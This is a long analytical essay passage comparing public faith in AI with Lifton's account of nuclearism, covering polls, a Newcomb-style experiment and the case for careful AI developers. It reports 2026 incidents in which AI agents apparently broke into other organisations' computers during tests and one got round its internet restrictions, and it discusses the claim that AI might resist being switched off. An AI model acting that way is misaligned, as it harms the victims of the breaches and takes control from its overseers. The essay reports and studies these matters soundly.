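| 1 | 18 to 1 | 95% | 9 to 4 | 69% |
| 2 | 36 to 1 | 97% | 9 to 16 | 36% |
| 3 | 72 to 1 | 99% | 9 to 64 | 12% |

Anna could defend her weights, though they may look perverse. She could assume that any system has a 1 per cent chance of a serious fault each year, and that a safe system catches 98 per cent of its faults while an unsafe one catches 49 per cent. A near miss is a fault that someone catches, so its yearly chance is 0.98 per cent in the safe system and 0.49 per cent in the unsafe one. Ben accepts these catch rates but believes that unsafe systems have eight times as many faults, which would make the yearly chance of a near miss in an unsafe system 3.92 per cent, four times the figure for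 a safe one. They disagree about how often unsafe systems have faults, and engineers could help them by counting faults in systems of known quality.

They would also have to decide whether the three near misses are separate pieces of evidence. The alarms of 3 and 6 June 1980 came from the same chip, so anyone who counts them as two independent successes or failures will revise their judgment too much.

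Anna and Ben are biased if they chose these weights to protect the conclusion they want, but not if the weights reflect what they honestly believe about faults. Their beliefs about other outcomes can reveal such bias, because if one possible outcome would raise a person's confidence, another must lower it. Anna thinks safe and unsafe systems have faults equally often, so a year without faults should not change her confidence. If she called that year reassuring too, she would contradict her own assumption. Her reasoning is consistent, but only an accident can lower her confidence, which is too late to prevent it. Even after three near misses and one disaster, she would still be about 74 per cent sure that the system was safe.

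If Ben thinks that unsafe systems have many more faults, then years without a fault must raise his confidence that the system is safe. Ten such years should roughly double his odds that it is safe, from 9 to 1 to nearly 19 to 1, or about 95 per cent. If he dismisses those years as luck and counts only the near misses, he is protecting a conclusion just as a believer in the weapons would be.

Dillon and Tinsley's experiments suggest that people lean towards Anna's reading even when they don't depend on the system, since their participants were judging a space mission. A strategist who found the June 1980 alarm reassuring may therefore have made a common mistake without any special attachment to the bomb. To test whether dependence adds to this tendency, researchers could have people write down their weights before learning which of two systems will protect them, and then describe the same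 near miss in both. If people became more forgiving of a fault once their own safety depended on the system, they would be changing their weights to suit a protector. A simpler check is to compare how people judge the other side's weapons. An American who took comfort from the way officers handled the false alarm in Nebraska should have taken the same comfort from an identical alarm in Moscow, unless she had separate evidence that Soviet officers caught fewer mistakes.

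## Do people place a comparable faith in AI?

Almost ten years before ChatGPT appeared, Lifton noticed that Americans regarded robotic weapons somewhat as they regarded the bomb. In April 2013 he published "10 Reflections on Drones", a two-part column on HuffPost. The United States was then killing suspected terrorists in Pakistan with armed drones that operators flew from thousands of miles away. Lifton wrote about the lure of an "intelligent, nonhuman killing machine", which has no feelings and lets its users suppress their own. He considered this an extreme form of psychic numbing.

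In the second part of the column, also on HuffPost, Lifton called drones a "rescue technology", one that people expect to turn a failed policy around. American soldiers fighting insurgents in Vietnam, Iraq and Afghanistan often could not tell fighters from civilians, and some committed atrocities. Drones seemed to solve this problem because they needed no troops on the ground. Lifton objected that drones killed civilians too, and that informants could use false tips to get rid of personal enemies. *Robert Jay Lifton on drone wars* (2013) summarises an interview from that spring in which he placed drones in a line of technological wonders that were supposed to save American lives in war. Many soldiers had believed the same of the atomic bomb in 1945.

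Lifton thought Americans felt they would always own and control drone technology, as they had felt about nuclear weapons, although 76 countries already had drones. He also thought that when a supposed panacea goes terribly wrong, people may either embrace it more strongly, to deny that it can fail, or use it less. He saw both reactions in the United States but, as with nuclear winter, did not explain who would react in which way.

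Other parts of the comparison fit less well. Lifton reported that the drones inspired such fear and awe that people saw them as supernatural, but those people were Pakistanis who lived under the drones, not the Americans who relied on them. In nuclearism, the same person is supposed to feel the awe and depend on the weapon. The drone operators also weren't always numb. They watched people die on their screens, and Lifton cited research finding that their mental health suffered as much as that of combat pilots.

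Lifton's last reflection comes closest to AI. He thought people wanted total control over their surroundings but also wanted to hand "the burden of human agency" to an advanced technology. In 2013 people still guided drones to their targets, though he expected that some machines would soon act too fast for anyone to intervene. A system that makes its own decisions would relieve people of much more of this burden than a guided drone does. But people can want to be rid of a decision without wanting protection from death, and those who are said to have faith in AI may want neither.

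### Four attitudes to AI

Someone may expect large benefits from AI, rely on it for daily tasks, count on it to defend against threats (including other AI), or hope that it will deliver people from death or from history. These attitudes often go together, but a person can hold one without the others. An accountant may use a chatbot every day and expect only quicker spreadsheets, and a general may want AI for air defence but reject the idea that it could make people immortal.

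Dario Amodei, who runs the AI developer Anthropic, describes the benefits of AI in detail in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. He imagines "powerful AI" as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" and guesses that it could produce the next 50 to 100 years of biological progress in 5 to 10 years. He estimates that more than half of the progress in biology comes from major discoveries made about once a year, often new tools such as the gene-editing technique CRISPR. A small number of researchers make these discoveries, often years later than they could have, so he infers that biology is short of talent. He thinks far more talent could make such discoveries come ten times as fast, but doubts that they could come a hundred times as fast, because experiments take time and some discoveries depend on earlier ones.

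Amodei calls this guesswork about what might happen "if everything goes right". A biologist could reply that slow experiments hold her field back more than a shortage of ideas does, and evidence could settle the disagreement. AI has already produced one benefit in AlphaFold, a system that predicts the shapes of proteins and won its creators a Nobel Prize, though Amodei concedes that it is a narrow tool. His forecast may be far too optimistic, but it is faith only if he would keep to it whatever biologists found.

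People can rely on AI for daily tasks without holding any view of the future. *The Same Old Fantasies Behind AI and New Technology* (Farrell, 2025) distinguishes AI as a working technology from AI as a myth. The working technology helps scientists simulate weather and protein folding, and helps ordinary people summarise information. Sam Altman, who runs the AI developer OpenAI, made a much grander claim in his June 2025 essay "The Gentle Singularity", writing that ChatGPT "is already more powerful than any human who has ever lived" (quoted in Windows Central). A person who asks ChatGPT to shorten a letter doesn't have to believe this, and can judge the result by reading it.

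Counting on AI for defence is closer to what Lifton and Falk criticised. Amodei wants a coalition of democracies to gain a clear lead in powerful AI by securing its supply of chips, building quickly, and blocking or delaying its adversaries. The coalition would use AI to achieve "robust military superiority" and offer the benefits of AI to countries that support it. He hopes that even hostile governments would eventually find it better to accept the offer than to compete. The democracies would also use AI to counter propaganda from autocracies, some of it presumably made by AI. If everything worked, their temporary lead might become permanent and produce an "eternal 1991", a reference to the year the Soviet Union collapsed.

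American officials have had similar hopes. Farrell writes that prominent people in the Biden administration expected AI to start improving itself soon, and that this was the main reason they denied China the most advanced chips. They thought the United States would gain a lasting advantage if it stayed ahead for a couple of years. Farrell also writes that Jake Sullivan, the national security adviser, warned of a catastrophe if China controlled the "potentially god-like powers" of AI.

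As in Falk's history of the nuclear arms race, these officials sought safety in a lead over a rival that has a strong incentive to catch up. Farrell calls the policy a risky bet and points to the Chinese company DeepSeek, whose success suggested that controlling chips might not hold China back as much as the officials believed. But Amodei thinks the strategy he is relying on could fail. He does not assume that AI will bring peace, sees no strong reason to think that it favours democracy, and writes that the triumph of democracy is "perhaps not even likely".

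The most ambitious hope is for deliverance. The futurist Ray Kurzweil helped popularise the term "singularity" for the point when machine intelligence passes human intelligence and transforms the world. In 2005, according to Fortune (2026), he predicted that AI would reach human level around 2029 and that people and computers would essentially merge around 2045. *AI apocalypse?*, an Associated Press article (Fauria, 2025), reports that Kurzweil eventually answered "yes" when asked whether AI is his religion, and that it gives him a sense of purpose. Amodei's hopes are more modest, but he also writes that today's children may, with luck, live as long as they want.

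Altman's title borrows Kurzweil's word "singularity", but he forecasts fast technical progress. A person could accept his whole forecast without expecting to live longer than people do now. Kahn (2025), in *Past the event horizon?*, reports Altman's claim that humanity has passed the point at which AI begins to improve itself. An event horizon is the boundary around a black hole from which nothing can return. *Sam Altman's 'gentle singularity' message to an anxious public* explains the process he has in mind, in which AI speeds up research, the research produces better AI and robots, and the robots build the infrastructure for still more powerful AI.

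Critics objected mostly to the word "gentle". The blogger thezvi, in *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*, thanked Altman for sharing his thoughts but accused him of trying to convince people that everything would be fine, when by default it would not be. Ars Technica's *What the heck is wrong with our AI overlords?* (2026) describes the essay's central thesis as "AI is all upside". By July 2026, Altman was looking past superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human), telling an interviewer that he was thinking about "the next thing" for the first time in more than ten years. He is very confident in his forecast, but only his response to bad news would show whether that confidence is faith.

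### Does hope for AI resemble a religion?

Robert Geraci, who studies religion and technology at Knox College, noticed apocalyptic language about AI in the early 2000s and wrote *Apocalyptic AI* (2010) about it. Apocalypse originally meant revelation, and ancient Jews and Christians took comfort in such revelations when they were persecuted. As Geraci explains to Fauria, God promised them a new world where they would live in glorious new bodies. He thinks Kurzweil and others kept this story but replaced God with "cosmic science laws".

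Geraci offers two explanations for the spread of such language. One is that Altman now has a financial incentive to say that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at most intellectual work, is close. The other is that people in Silicon Valley who have given up ordinary religion still want transcendence and find it in impressive machines. If money is the reason, the language should become more modest when investors lose interest, whereas people who need transcendence should keep using it.

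Greg Epstein, a humanist chaplain at Harvard and MIT, has collected cases that go beyond language. His *Silicon Valley’s Obsession With AI Looks a Lot Like Religion* describes Way of the Future, a church that the engineer Anthony Levandowski registered with the American tax authorities. Its stated purpose included the "worship of a Godhead based on Artificial Intelligence". Levandowski closed it in 2021 and gave its remaining funds of more than $172,000 to a civil rights organisation. In 2023 he announced its return and said a "couple thousand people" were joining him. The founder himself described this as worship, and no one has shown as much for the bomb. But the figure is Levandowski's own, and a couple of thousand people are a tiny part of the public.

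Epstein also interviewed Lincoln Cannon, a leading thinker among Mormon transhumanists, who combine their Christian faith with a belief that technology will transform human beings. Cannon told him that the resurrection of the dead and the singularity were "the same thing" in his mind. Epstein offers Cannon as an example to readers who doubt that anyone seriously holds such beliefs. Cannon does hold them, but he was already religious in the ordinary sense, and his example doesn't show that engineers who have never thought about resurrection hold them too.

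Epstein's explanation is close to Lifton's. He says people are afraid because their lives are short and they control little of what happens to them, and some escape into an enormous story. He cites the anthropologist Ernest Becker's idea of the denial of death. The experiments on mortality salience and compensatory control only weakly supported the same idea about weapons, and they support it no better here.

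In *More Everything Forever*, the science writer Adam Becker criticises the "ideology of technological salvation". He argues that its believers think AI will solve every other problem once people make it obey human values. Farrell, who reviewed the book, compares them with the Renaissance alchemists who promised kings gold and eternal life. Becker objects that this hope hides difficult political choices that people can make only if they accept physical limits. His objection is useful because it concerns the consequences of the belief, which don't depend on whether anyone thinks of AI as a god. A government that neglects a disease because it expects AI to cure everything will have more sick people if the cure comes late.

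The hope could have a religious origin and still be true. Farrell recalls the sociologist Max Weber's argument that Calvinists' fear of damnation made them work and save, which helped create modern capitalism. Their savings paid for real factories, whether or not their theology was true. Becker grants that the visions of AI are not inherently stupid, and Farrell thinks researchers might never have made the early breakthroughs without them.

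### The same charge against people who fear AI

Critics use the same comparison against people who think AI could kill everyone. In *The AI Apocalypse*, Thelot (2026) finds six stages in religious stories about the end of the world and matches each to the case for AI risk.

| Stage | In the story about AI |
|---|---|
| A spoiled world | Human bodies and minds are limited |
| A prophecy | AI will free people from those limits |
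| A time of suffering | People lose their jobs and society is upended |
| A threat to everyone | Superintelligent AI does not share human values |
| A rescue | Researchers work out how to make AI share them |
| A perfect world | AI brings abundance, and people live on in digital form |

Thelot concludes that the warnings matter less for policy than as an expression of "repressed ancient anxieties", but this doesn't follow. One of Thelot's own examples is a secular version of the story, in which scientists work out at the last second how to divert an approaching asteroid. If astronomers found a real asteroid heading for the earth, their warning would fit most of the pattern, and a government that ignored it for that reason would be making a terrible mistake.

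Thelot also mentions a list of more than 200 dates on which people have expected an apocalypse. This is a better argument, because it shows that such predictions are often wrong and that a new one needs good evidence. But the list could not include a correct prediction of human extinction, since nobody would be left to add it. Most of its entries also come from readings of scripture, while the case for AI risk rests on claims about how machines behave. Thelot describes one such claim, that a system with almost any goal would have reason to gather resources and resist being switched off. Researchers can test this claim on actual systems, and any resemblance to the Book of Revelation would not affect the result.

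Russell Johnson, who teaches religion at the University of Chicago, suggests instead in Religion News Service's *The grim satisfaction of AI doomsaying* that dire warnings make AI seem powerful and inevitable, so frightened people decide to build it themselves and keep it in the right hands. He cites the linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna, who write in *The AI Con*, "Scratch a Doomer and find a Booster." Johnson compares these frightened people with believers who find predictions of the end reassuring because they are on the side of the God who will bring it about. This closely resembles Lifton's account of terror turning into awe and then attachment.

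Some people fit this description, but others don't. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for work that underlies today's AI, calls the technology "godlike", which sounds like awe, yet he left Google and began urging the public to press politicians to act. The physicist Max Tegmark helped organise a 2023 letter, signed by more than 33,000 people, that asked developers to pause the training of their most powerful systems. Tegmark also accuses some companies of a "pseudoreligious pursuit to try to build an alternative God", whereas Thelot makes the charge of religion against people who share Tegmark's fears. Johnson offers no survey to show how often fear leads to attachment. A researcher could find out by giving some people a warning about extinction and others a warning about fraud, then asking both groups whether their country should build more powerful AI.

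The comparison with religion would discredit hope and fear about AI equally, so it can't help anyone choose between them. At most it gives a reason to check their shared assumption that AI will become enormously powerful. Farrell disputes that assumption directly. In June 2025 he wrote that he and most members of a leading association of AI researchers doubted that current methods would soon lead to AI that improves itself. This claim is about the technology itself, so people can test it against newer systems.

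### Giving up a dollar because of an AI's prediction

These essays show only what a few prominent people think. *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* (Naito and Shirado, 2026) reports four preregistered studies of how ordinary people behave, with 1,305 participants. Naito and Shirado adapted Newcomb's paradox, a philosophical puzzle about how to make a choice that someone has already predicted.

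Each participant saw two boxes and could take both or only Box B. Box A held one dollar. An AI had supposedly already predicted the participant's choice, and the contents of Box B depended on that prediction, so the choice itself could not change them. Box B held three dollars if the AI had predicted that the participant would take only that box, and nothing if it had predicted that they would take both.

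Since the contents are fixed, taking both boxes always pays a dollar more. But someone who thinks the AI is good at predicting may see leaving Box A as a sign that the three dollars are in Box B, because the AI fills Box B for people it expects to leave Box A. Naito and Shirado measured how many people gave up the sure dollar, or its equivalent in an imagined situation.

| Study | People | Random device or no prediction | AI prediction | Human expert's prediction |
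|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: boxes | 200 | 26.0% | 41.0% | – |
| 2: boxes, no contact with the device or AI beforehand | 601 in both versions | 15.3% | 45.0% | – |
| 2: boxes, after a random draw or a chat with the AI | 601 in both versions | 15.3% | 42.0% | – |
| 3: imagined situations | 303 | 10.6% | 26.7% | 36.6% |

Across the first two studies, an AI prediction multiplied the odds of giving up the dollar by 3.39 (95 per cent confidence interval 2.45 to 4.70). Odds are the ratio of people who do something to people who don't, so they grow faster than percentages. In the second study, the share of people who gave up the dollar roughly tripled. Naito and Shirado write that over 40 per cent of participants treated the AI as an authority on their own behaviour, but this is too high, because some people also gave up the dollar when a random device filled the box. The AI prediction raised the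 share who gave it up by about 15 percentage points in the first study and 28 in the second.

The AI did not predict anything. In the first study the program always put three dollars in Box B, so people who took only that box got three dollars when they could have had four by taking both. Naito and Shirado calculate that these choices cost participants between 10.7 and 42.9 per cent of their possible earnings. The higher figure applies if the AI always predicts that people will take both boxes, because someone who then takes only Box B gets nothing.

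In the third study, people imagined situations such as a job search in which a company has already decided whether to make them an offer, based on a prediction of whether they will go to interviews elsewhere. They then chose whether to turn down another interview, which was the equivalent of leaving the dollar behind. More people made this kind of choice when an AI had made the prediction than when there was no prediction. But a human expert, such as an experienced manager, had a somewhat larger effect than the AI (odds ratio 1.67, p = 0.032), so the study does not suggest that people have a special reverence for machines.

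The participants' beliefs also complicate the use of "faith" in the title. In the second study, people thought the AI would predict their choice correctly about 62 or 63 times in 100, although they had no information about its accuracy. At 62 per cent, even someone who treats their own choice as evidence should take both boxes. Taking only Box B would pay an average of 3 × 0.62, or $1.86, while taking both would pay 1 + 3 × 0.38, or $2.14. For such a person, taking only Box B pays more on average only if the AI is right more than two-thirds of the time. People who gave up the dollar were not clearly more confident in the AI's accuracy than people who took it, and liking AI made no difference either. Those who knew more about AI were more likely to give up the dollar, as were those who liked taking risks.

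Naito and Shirado explain the choice by "internal coherence", a tendency to act in line with what one expects to do, which leads a person to treat the choice and the prediction as linked. Their statistical model with this tendency fitted the choices slightly better than one in which everyone treated the choice as evidence, but they estimated the tendency from the same choices rather than measuring it separately. Some participants gave other explanations. One thought the AI would expect a careful decision and "did the opposite". This person was trying to outwit the AI rather than defer to it, and the plan made no sense, because Box B would be empty if the AI had expected them to take both.

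The fourth study comes closest to a test of faith, because its 201 participants played five rounds and saw after each one whether the AI had been right. For about half of them, the AI always predicted that they would take both boxes. Fewer people in this group left the dollar behind as the rounds went on, but 30.6 per cent still did in the last round, twice the 15.3 per cent in the random condition of the second study (p = 0.003). Naito and Shirado say the effect remained after five failed predictions in a row.

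This overstates what people had seen. The AI failed only when someone took Box B alone, so anyone who took both boxes saw it succeed. Participants had seen the results of only four rounds before their last choice. The comparison group also came from another study and played just once. The effect may well persist, but a better test would compare people who had all seen the AI fail equally often.

The ratings of accuracy suggest that people learned from the results. Although the average rating stayed close to 58 per cent throughout, Naito and Shirado's regression implies that ratings rose by about one point a round among people for whom the AI always predicted both boxes. The AI's accuracy was improving in that group because more of them took both. In the other group, where the AI was right only about half the time, ratings fell by about 1.3 points a round. These changes are small, but they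 follow the evidence, as warranted trust should.

The experiments show that announcing an AI's prediction can change what people choose, even though nobody has given them a reason to think the AI is accurate. They do not show whether people trust AI to protect them, because the AI did not guard anyone against a danger, participants risked at most a few dollars, and nobody had to judge whether AI was safe. Naito and Shirado also do not call the choice irrational in itself, since some philosophers defend leaving the dollar behind. To study faith in a protector, researchers could have an AI guard people's earnings against theft, let it fail several times, and see who still refuses to pay a few cents for a second guard.

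### How AI differs from the bomb

People use AI for everyday tasks, unlike nuclear warheads, so they have much more evidence about how well it works than they ever had about the bomb. Someone who relies on a chatbot for translation will soon hear from a puzzled reader if it works badly, but a citizen who relies on deterrence may never learn whether it worked. The evidence about AI is mostly about everyday tasks, though. A thousand good translations are a reason to expect another one, but not to think that a far more capable system would stay under human control. The weapons tests at Livermore were similarly limited as evidence about deterrence, since they could show that a weapon would explode but not that it would prevent an attack.

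People can also check many of the benefits that developers predict. If AI helps to produce a cancer drug, doctors can give it to randomly chosen patients and compare their survival with that of other patients. Nobody can run such a trial to find out whether nuclear weapons prevent war. Still, a forecast about AI is easy to check only if it has a date and a clear meaning. Kurzweil gave years, so people will be able to see whether he was right. Amodei's five to ten years begin when powerful AI arrives, which he thought could happen as early as 2026 or much later. Someone defending his forecast could keep saying that powerful AI had not arrived yet.

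Nuclear weapons protect people by threatening attackers, but AI would mostly protect them by performing tasks, such as finding a flaw in a bank's software before a thief does. Engineers can test such a defence by staging attacks, and one that fails loses people's trust. The comparison with nuclear weapons is a good one for the military superiority that Amodei wants AI to give the democracies, because that would work partly as a threat. It could alarm rivals into acting first, as Lifton feared a missile shield would.

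AI could also become dangerous through its own actions. A missile stays in its silo unless a person or a faulty system launches it, but Lifton already imagined drones that might turn on their operators. Someone who counts on one AI to defend against another therefore has to ask whether the defender is reliable as well as strong enough.

Some people who build AI warn the public about it while still building it. Amodei begins his essay with the risks and says they are the only thing standing between humanity and a good future. General Butler, by contrast, called for the abolition of nuclear weapons only after he retired. People who hear such warnings from the builders should find it harder to ignore the danger. But Tegmark says the heads of the four big American AI companies all say that AI is "so dangerous and so scary that I have to do it and nobody else". A builder can be frank about the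 danger and still have the kind of hope that Lifton criticised, as Oppenheimer and Bohr did.

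## Could trust in AI developers distort judgements of AI risk?

Tegmark's complaint about the heads of the AI companies is unfair in one respect, because a person can think AI is dangerous and still have a respectable reason to build it. If somebody else will build it anyway, careful developers should build it first and use it to defend everyone against worse systems.

### The protector argument

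If a careful company stops developing AI, its rivals take over its customers and engineers, and people who worry less build powerful AI a little later. If the company keeps its lead, it can test each new kind of system before anyone else has one, let its safety researchers study the newest models, and show legislators which precautions are practical. It can also use its AI to find flaws in a hospital's software before a criminal finds them with AI. Amodei applies the same reasoning to countries when he hopes for a leading coalition of democracies.

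The AI researcher Yann LeCun thinks AI can defend people against harmful AI, but he does not think any developer needs to be in the lead. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) reconstructs his reasoning from a podcast interview. He expects everyone to have an AI assistant that blocks manipulative AI much as a filter blocks spam, and breakthroughs to spread too fast for any one company to keep an advantage. If he is right, the public needs many ordinary AI defenders and has no special reason to want a particular company to win.

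The argument for a careful leader depends on numbers that nobody knows, so the ones here are made up. Suppose the chance of a catastrophe is 20 per cent if a careless company is first and 10 per cent if a careful one is. A careful company that joins a race between careless ones and has an even chance of winning reduces the risk from 20 to 15 per cent. But another competitor may make everyone hurry. If the extra haste adds more than 5 percentage points to the risk, whoever wins, the careful company has made a catastrophe more likely. If its own system would really carry a risk of 16 per cent rather than 10, 2 points of extra haste are enough to cancel the benefit.

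Outsiders cannot measure how careful a company is, so they have to take much of that 10 per cent on trust. Someone who overestimates the company's care will also overestimate the benefit of the company joining the race.

Deterrence is similar in that governments also rely for protection on the kind of weapon that threatens them, and in both cases stopping alone looks foolish. But two countries that can both retaliate don't, in theory, need to be ahead of each other, whereas an AI developer acting as a protector has to stay ahead. The AI argument is therefore closer to the case for a missile shield, or to America's early attempt to keep its nuclear advantage. Every company that considers itself careful has a reason to hurry, and none can say when it would be safe to slow down.

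A company that stops developing AI alone also risks less than a country that disarms alone, because it loses money and influence but doesn't get invaded. The public would bear most of the harm if the company stopped when the protector argument was right, or continued when it was wrong.

### Three mistakes a trusting person could make

A person who trusts an AI developer could take its warnings about danger as proof that it is safe. A company that talks openly about danger is probably more candid than one that doesn't, and candid companies may be more careful, so a warning is a fair reason to think slightly better of the company. But the warning contains no information about whether the company's safeguards work. Researchers could test for this mistake by giving two groups the same safety record and adding a public warning from the chief executive to one group's copy. The group that saw the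 warning would be making the mistake if it judged the company's systems safer than the other group did, by more than the real records of candid and secretive companies would justify.

Trust could also lead people to let the company scrutinize itself. An official who thinks a developer is responsible may accept its own test results and see no need for an inspector. It would be evidence of this if people who trust a company more wanted fewer outside checks on it and read fewer independent reports about it, even when they knew that its own tests had missed something.

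People may also believe that only rival developers are dangerous. An admirer of one company may fear the same system if another company, or China, had built it. Researchers could test for this by describing the same incident to everyone and changing only the developer's name. The summer of 2026 offered a natural comparison, when OpenAI's agents and Anthropic's models both broke into other organisations' computers during safety tests. Someone can judge the two cases differently, since they differed in scale and cause, but should be able to say which differences mattered and whether they would still matter if the names were swapped.

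### What people tell pollsters about the companies

Most Americans don't trust AI developers. If most people did, these mistakes could be widespread. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, 45 per cent of adults said they had no trust at all in the leaders of AI companies. The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* reports a Reuters/Ipsos poll of 1,277 adults that ended on 20 September. Other polls followed in October, including one by AP-NORC in Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026), one by ABC News, The Washington Post and Ipsos in The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*, and Navigator Research's *Americans Are Divided on AI but Few Approve of Trump’s Handling* (2026).

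| Poll | Date in 2026 | Subject of the question | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac | Published 30 September | Trust in the leaders of AI companies | 24% a lot or some, 74% not so much or none |
| Quinnipiac | Published 30 September | Whether future AI could threaten human survival | 38% very concerned, 35% somewhat concerned |
| Reuters/Ipsos | Ended 20 September | Whether AI companies have gone far enough to prevent serious harm | 73% worry that they have not |
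| AP-NORC | Published 8 October | The speed of AI development | 64% too fast |
| ABC/Post/Ipsos | October | Risk of human extinction from the growth of AI | 33% high risk |
| ABC/Post/Ipsos | October | Risk of AI hacking secure computer systems | 73% high risk |
| Navigator | 1–5 October | General view of AI | 46% favourable, 45% unfavourable |

The wording of poll questions about AI matters as much as it did in polls about the bomb. Nearly three-quarters of Americans are concerned that AI could threaten human survival, but only a third call the risk of extinction high. These answers are consistent, because people can be concerned about something they consider unlikely.

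Distrust was already common before the July break-in. In an earlier survey by Anthropic, 15 per cent of Americans trusted AI companies to make decisions about how AI is developed and used. LeoDex's *Anthropic Survey* puts the figure for independent experts at 43 per cent. The 15 per cent and Quinnipiac's 24 per cent don't show a trend, because having some trust in a company's leaders is a much weaker view than wanting them to make the decisions.

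Where pollsters repeated a question, opinions moved little, and not always in the same direction. Quinnipiac found that 53 per cent expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, about the same as in March. Reuters/Ipsos found that 39 per cent thought AI was having a negative effect on society, up from 36 per cent in August, but a three-point change in samples of this size could easily be chance. In Navigator's polls, opinion was 42 per cent favourable and 51 per cent unfavourable in September, and the balance had improved by early October. Over a longer period, Gallup (2026) found that attitudes had cooled, especially among young adults, after two years of improvement. None of these polls shows that trust in the companies collapsed over the summer, perhaps because it was already so low.

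Trust in particular companies is also hard to interpret. In Verasight's *June 2026 AI Survey* (2026), 90 per cent of 1,690 adults had heard of ChatGPT but only 51 per cent had heard of Claude, Anthropic's AI, so about half the public could hardly have trusted Claude by name. Axios (2026) reported in May that Anthropic ranked 15th for reputation among 100 highly visible brands. OpenAI's reputation score was one point higher among Republicans than among Democrats in 2024, and that gap had since grown to 12 points. Political loyalty probably affected the scores, since both parties were judging the same record, though people with different values can also weigh one record differently.

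### Do the people who trust the companies see less risk?

This can't be settled from national percentages, because they don't show how many of the 24 per cent who trust AI leaders also worry about survival. They do limit how common one of the three mistakes, leaving scrutiny to the company, could be. In Quinnipiac's poll, 86 per cent wanted AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development. Even if the other 14 per cent all trusted the companies, at least 10 per cent of respondents would still have both trusted the companies and wanted the standards. So at least two-fifths of those who trusted the companies had not simply left scrutiny to them.

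Party differences fit the idea that trust lowers perceived risk. Republicans trust most AI companies more than Democrats do, and in the ABC/Post/Ipsos poll 24 per cent of Republicans saw a high risk of extinction, compared with 40 per cent of Democrats. But the parties differ in many other ways, and Republicans who distrust OpenAI may be as worried as Democrats are.

*Anthropomorphism on Risk Perception* (Reani, He and Bao, 2026) measured trust and perceived risk in the same 1,256 people, who used an AI financial adviser that came in more and less humanlike versions. People who found the adviser more humanlike tended to have more trust in its competence and goodwill, and this trust lowered the risk they saw in following its advice. Trust in its competence lowered perceived risk for people who knew little about finance, but among those who knew a lot, a more humanlike adviser was associated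 with higher perceived risk.

This is close to the older finding that trust matters most where people know least. It also shows how a misleading cue can influence judgement, since a friendly manner is poor evidence that an investment is sound. But the danger was losing money on bad advice, and the participants were judging a program, not the company behind it. To test the protector argument, researchers would have to ask the same people how much they trust a named developer and how likely they think its systems are to escape control, then repeat both questions after an incident.

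### Field's survey of experts

Experts presumably depend less on a company's reputation, but they also disagree about the risk. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) asked 111 AI researchers, engineers and graduate students how well they knew certain ideas from AI safety and how far they agreed with nine statements about the risk. One idea was "instrumental convergence", the claim Thelot described about AI systems gathering resources and resisting being switched off. People who knew it better were less likely to agree that catastrophic risks are overstated. The correlation was −0.23, so familiarity accounts for about 5 per cent of the variation in that opinion.

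Other gaps were wider. Among those familiar with "scalable oversight" (ways for people to supervise systems more capable than themselves), 15 per cent thought we could always turn off a badly behaved AI, compared with 41 per cent of the rest. According to Field's abstract, only 21 per cent had heard of instrumental convergence, but in the results that is the share who knew it well or fairly well. Another 63 per cent had at most heard the term.

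Field suggests that some scepticism comes from not knowing the research. It could equally be that worry leads people to read about safety. Safety researchers could strengthen the correlation between knowledge and worry, because they know the terms and chose their jobs partly out of concern. At most ten of them took part, but even a few could matter, since they rated the claim that the risks are overstated at 1.57 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.27 among academics. The more worried experts also knew slightly less about ordinary machine learning, so a sceptic could argue that some of the worry comes from ignorance.

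In a small experiment within the survey, each participant read either one of three warnings about technology or an ordinary news article about AI. If ignorance were the main cause of scepticism, the warnings should have changed some minds, but opinions barely moved. A short excerpt teaches little, so this doesn't refute Field. About one in ten of the 1,090 people Field emailed replied, and only 87 reached the last third of the survey. Field also didn't ask whether anyone trusted an AI company. The correlation therefore can't show that trust, or any other bias, makes experts underestimate the danger.

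Koçak and colleagues offer a simpler explanation of expert disagreement. They used AI models to break down the arguments of guests on the Lex Fridman podcast and found 209 conclusions about existential risk, 87 of them optimistic and 106 pessimistic. The two sides mostly agreed about present facts but differed over forecasts and what causes what. For example, LeCun and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy both regard extinction as unacceptable, but disagree about how fast AI will improve and whether people could recover from a failure. People can honestly disagree about these questions without trusting or distrusting any company. But Koçak and colleagues studied what the guests said, not why they believed it, and trust could affect which forecast a person finds plausible.

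### The events of 2026 as a test

Faith, unlike warranted trust, does not fall in response to bad evidence, and there was plenty of it in 2026. In February, Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that Anthropic had dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, and would now pause only if it had a significant lead over its competitors. This follows from the protector argument, since a leader that stops while others are close behind lets them take the lead. It also means that the commitment to pause is weakest when competition is closest.

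People who trusted Anthropic because of that pledge should have trusted the company less after it removed the pledge, unless they had other reasons to trust it. A supporter could answer that the old pledge was unrealistic and that admitting this was honest. But if someone counted both the pledge and its removal in the company's favour, neither could have lowered their trust.

The break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, was a more serious test. OpenAI's agents attacked it from 11 to 13 July during an evaluation of their hacking ability. According to the *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), OpenAI found on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible, four days after Hugging Face had disclosed the attack. People who had left scrutiny to OpenAI now knew that the victim had noticed the attack first. According to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude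 models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026), Anthropic disclosed its own cases on 30 July, the earliest from April. This gave people who had thought only OpenAI was dangerous a reason to reconsider.

OpenAI then paused part of its training for two weeks in August, according to Axios's *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), and Anthropic wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. After another agent got round its internet restrictions on 20 September, OpenAI paused much more, and Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026) that it would not release its next model in October as planned. These pauses are evidence of care, because they cost money, and of danger, because the companies thought them necessary. Two reasonable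 people could read them in opposite ways, as Anna and Ben did with their near misses, but neither should count the care and ignore the danger.

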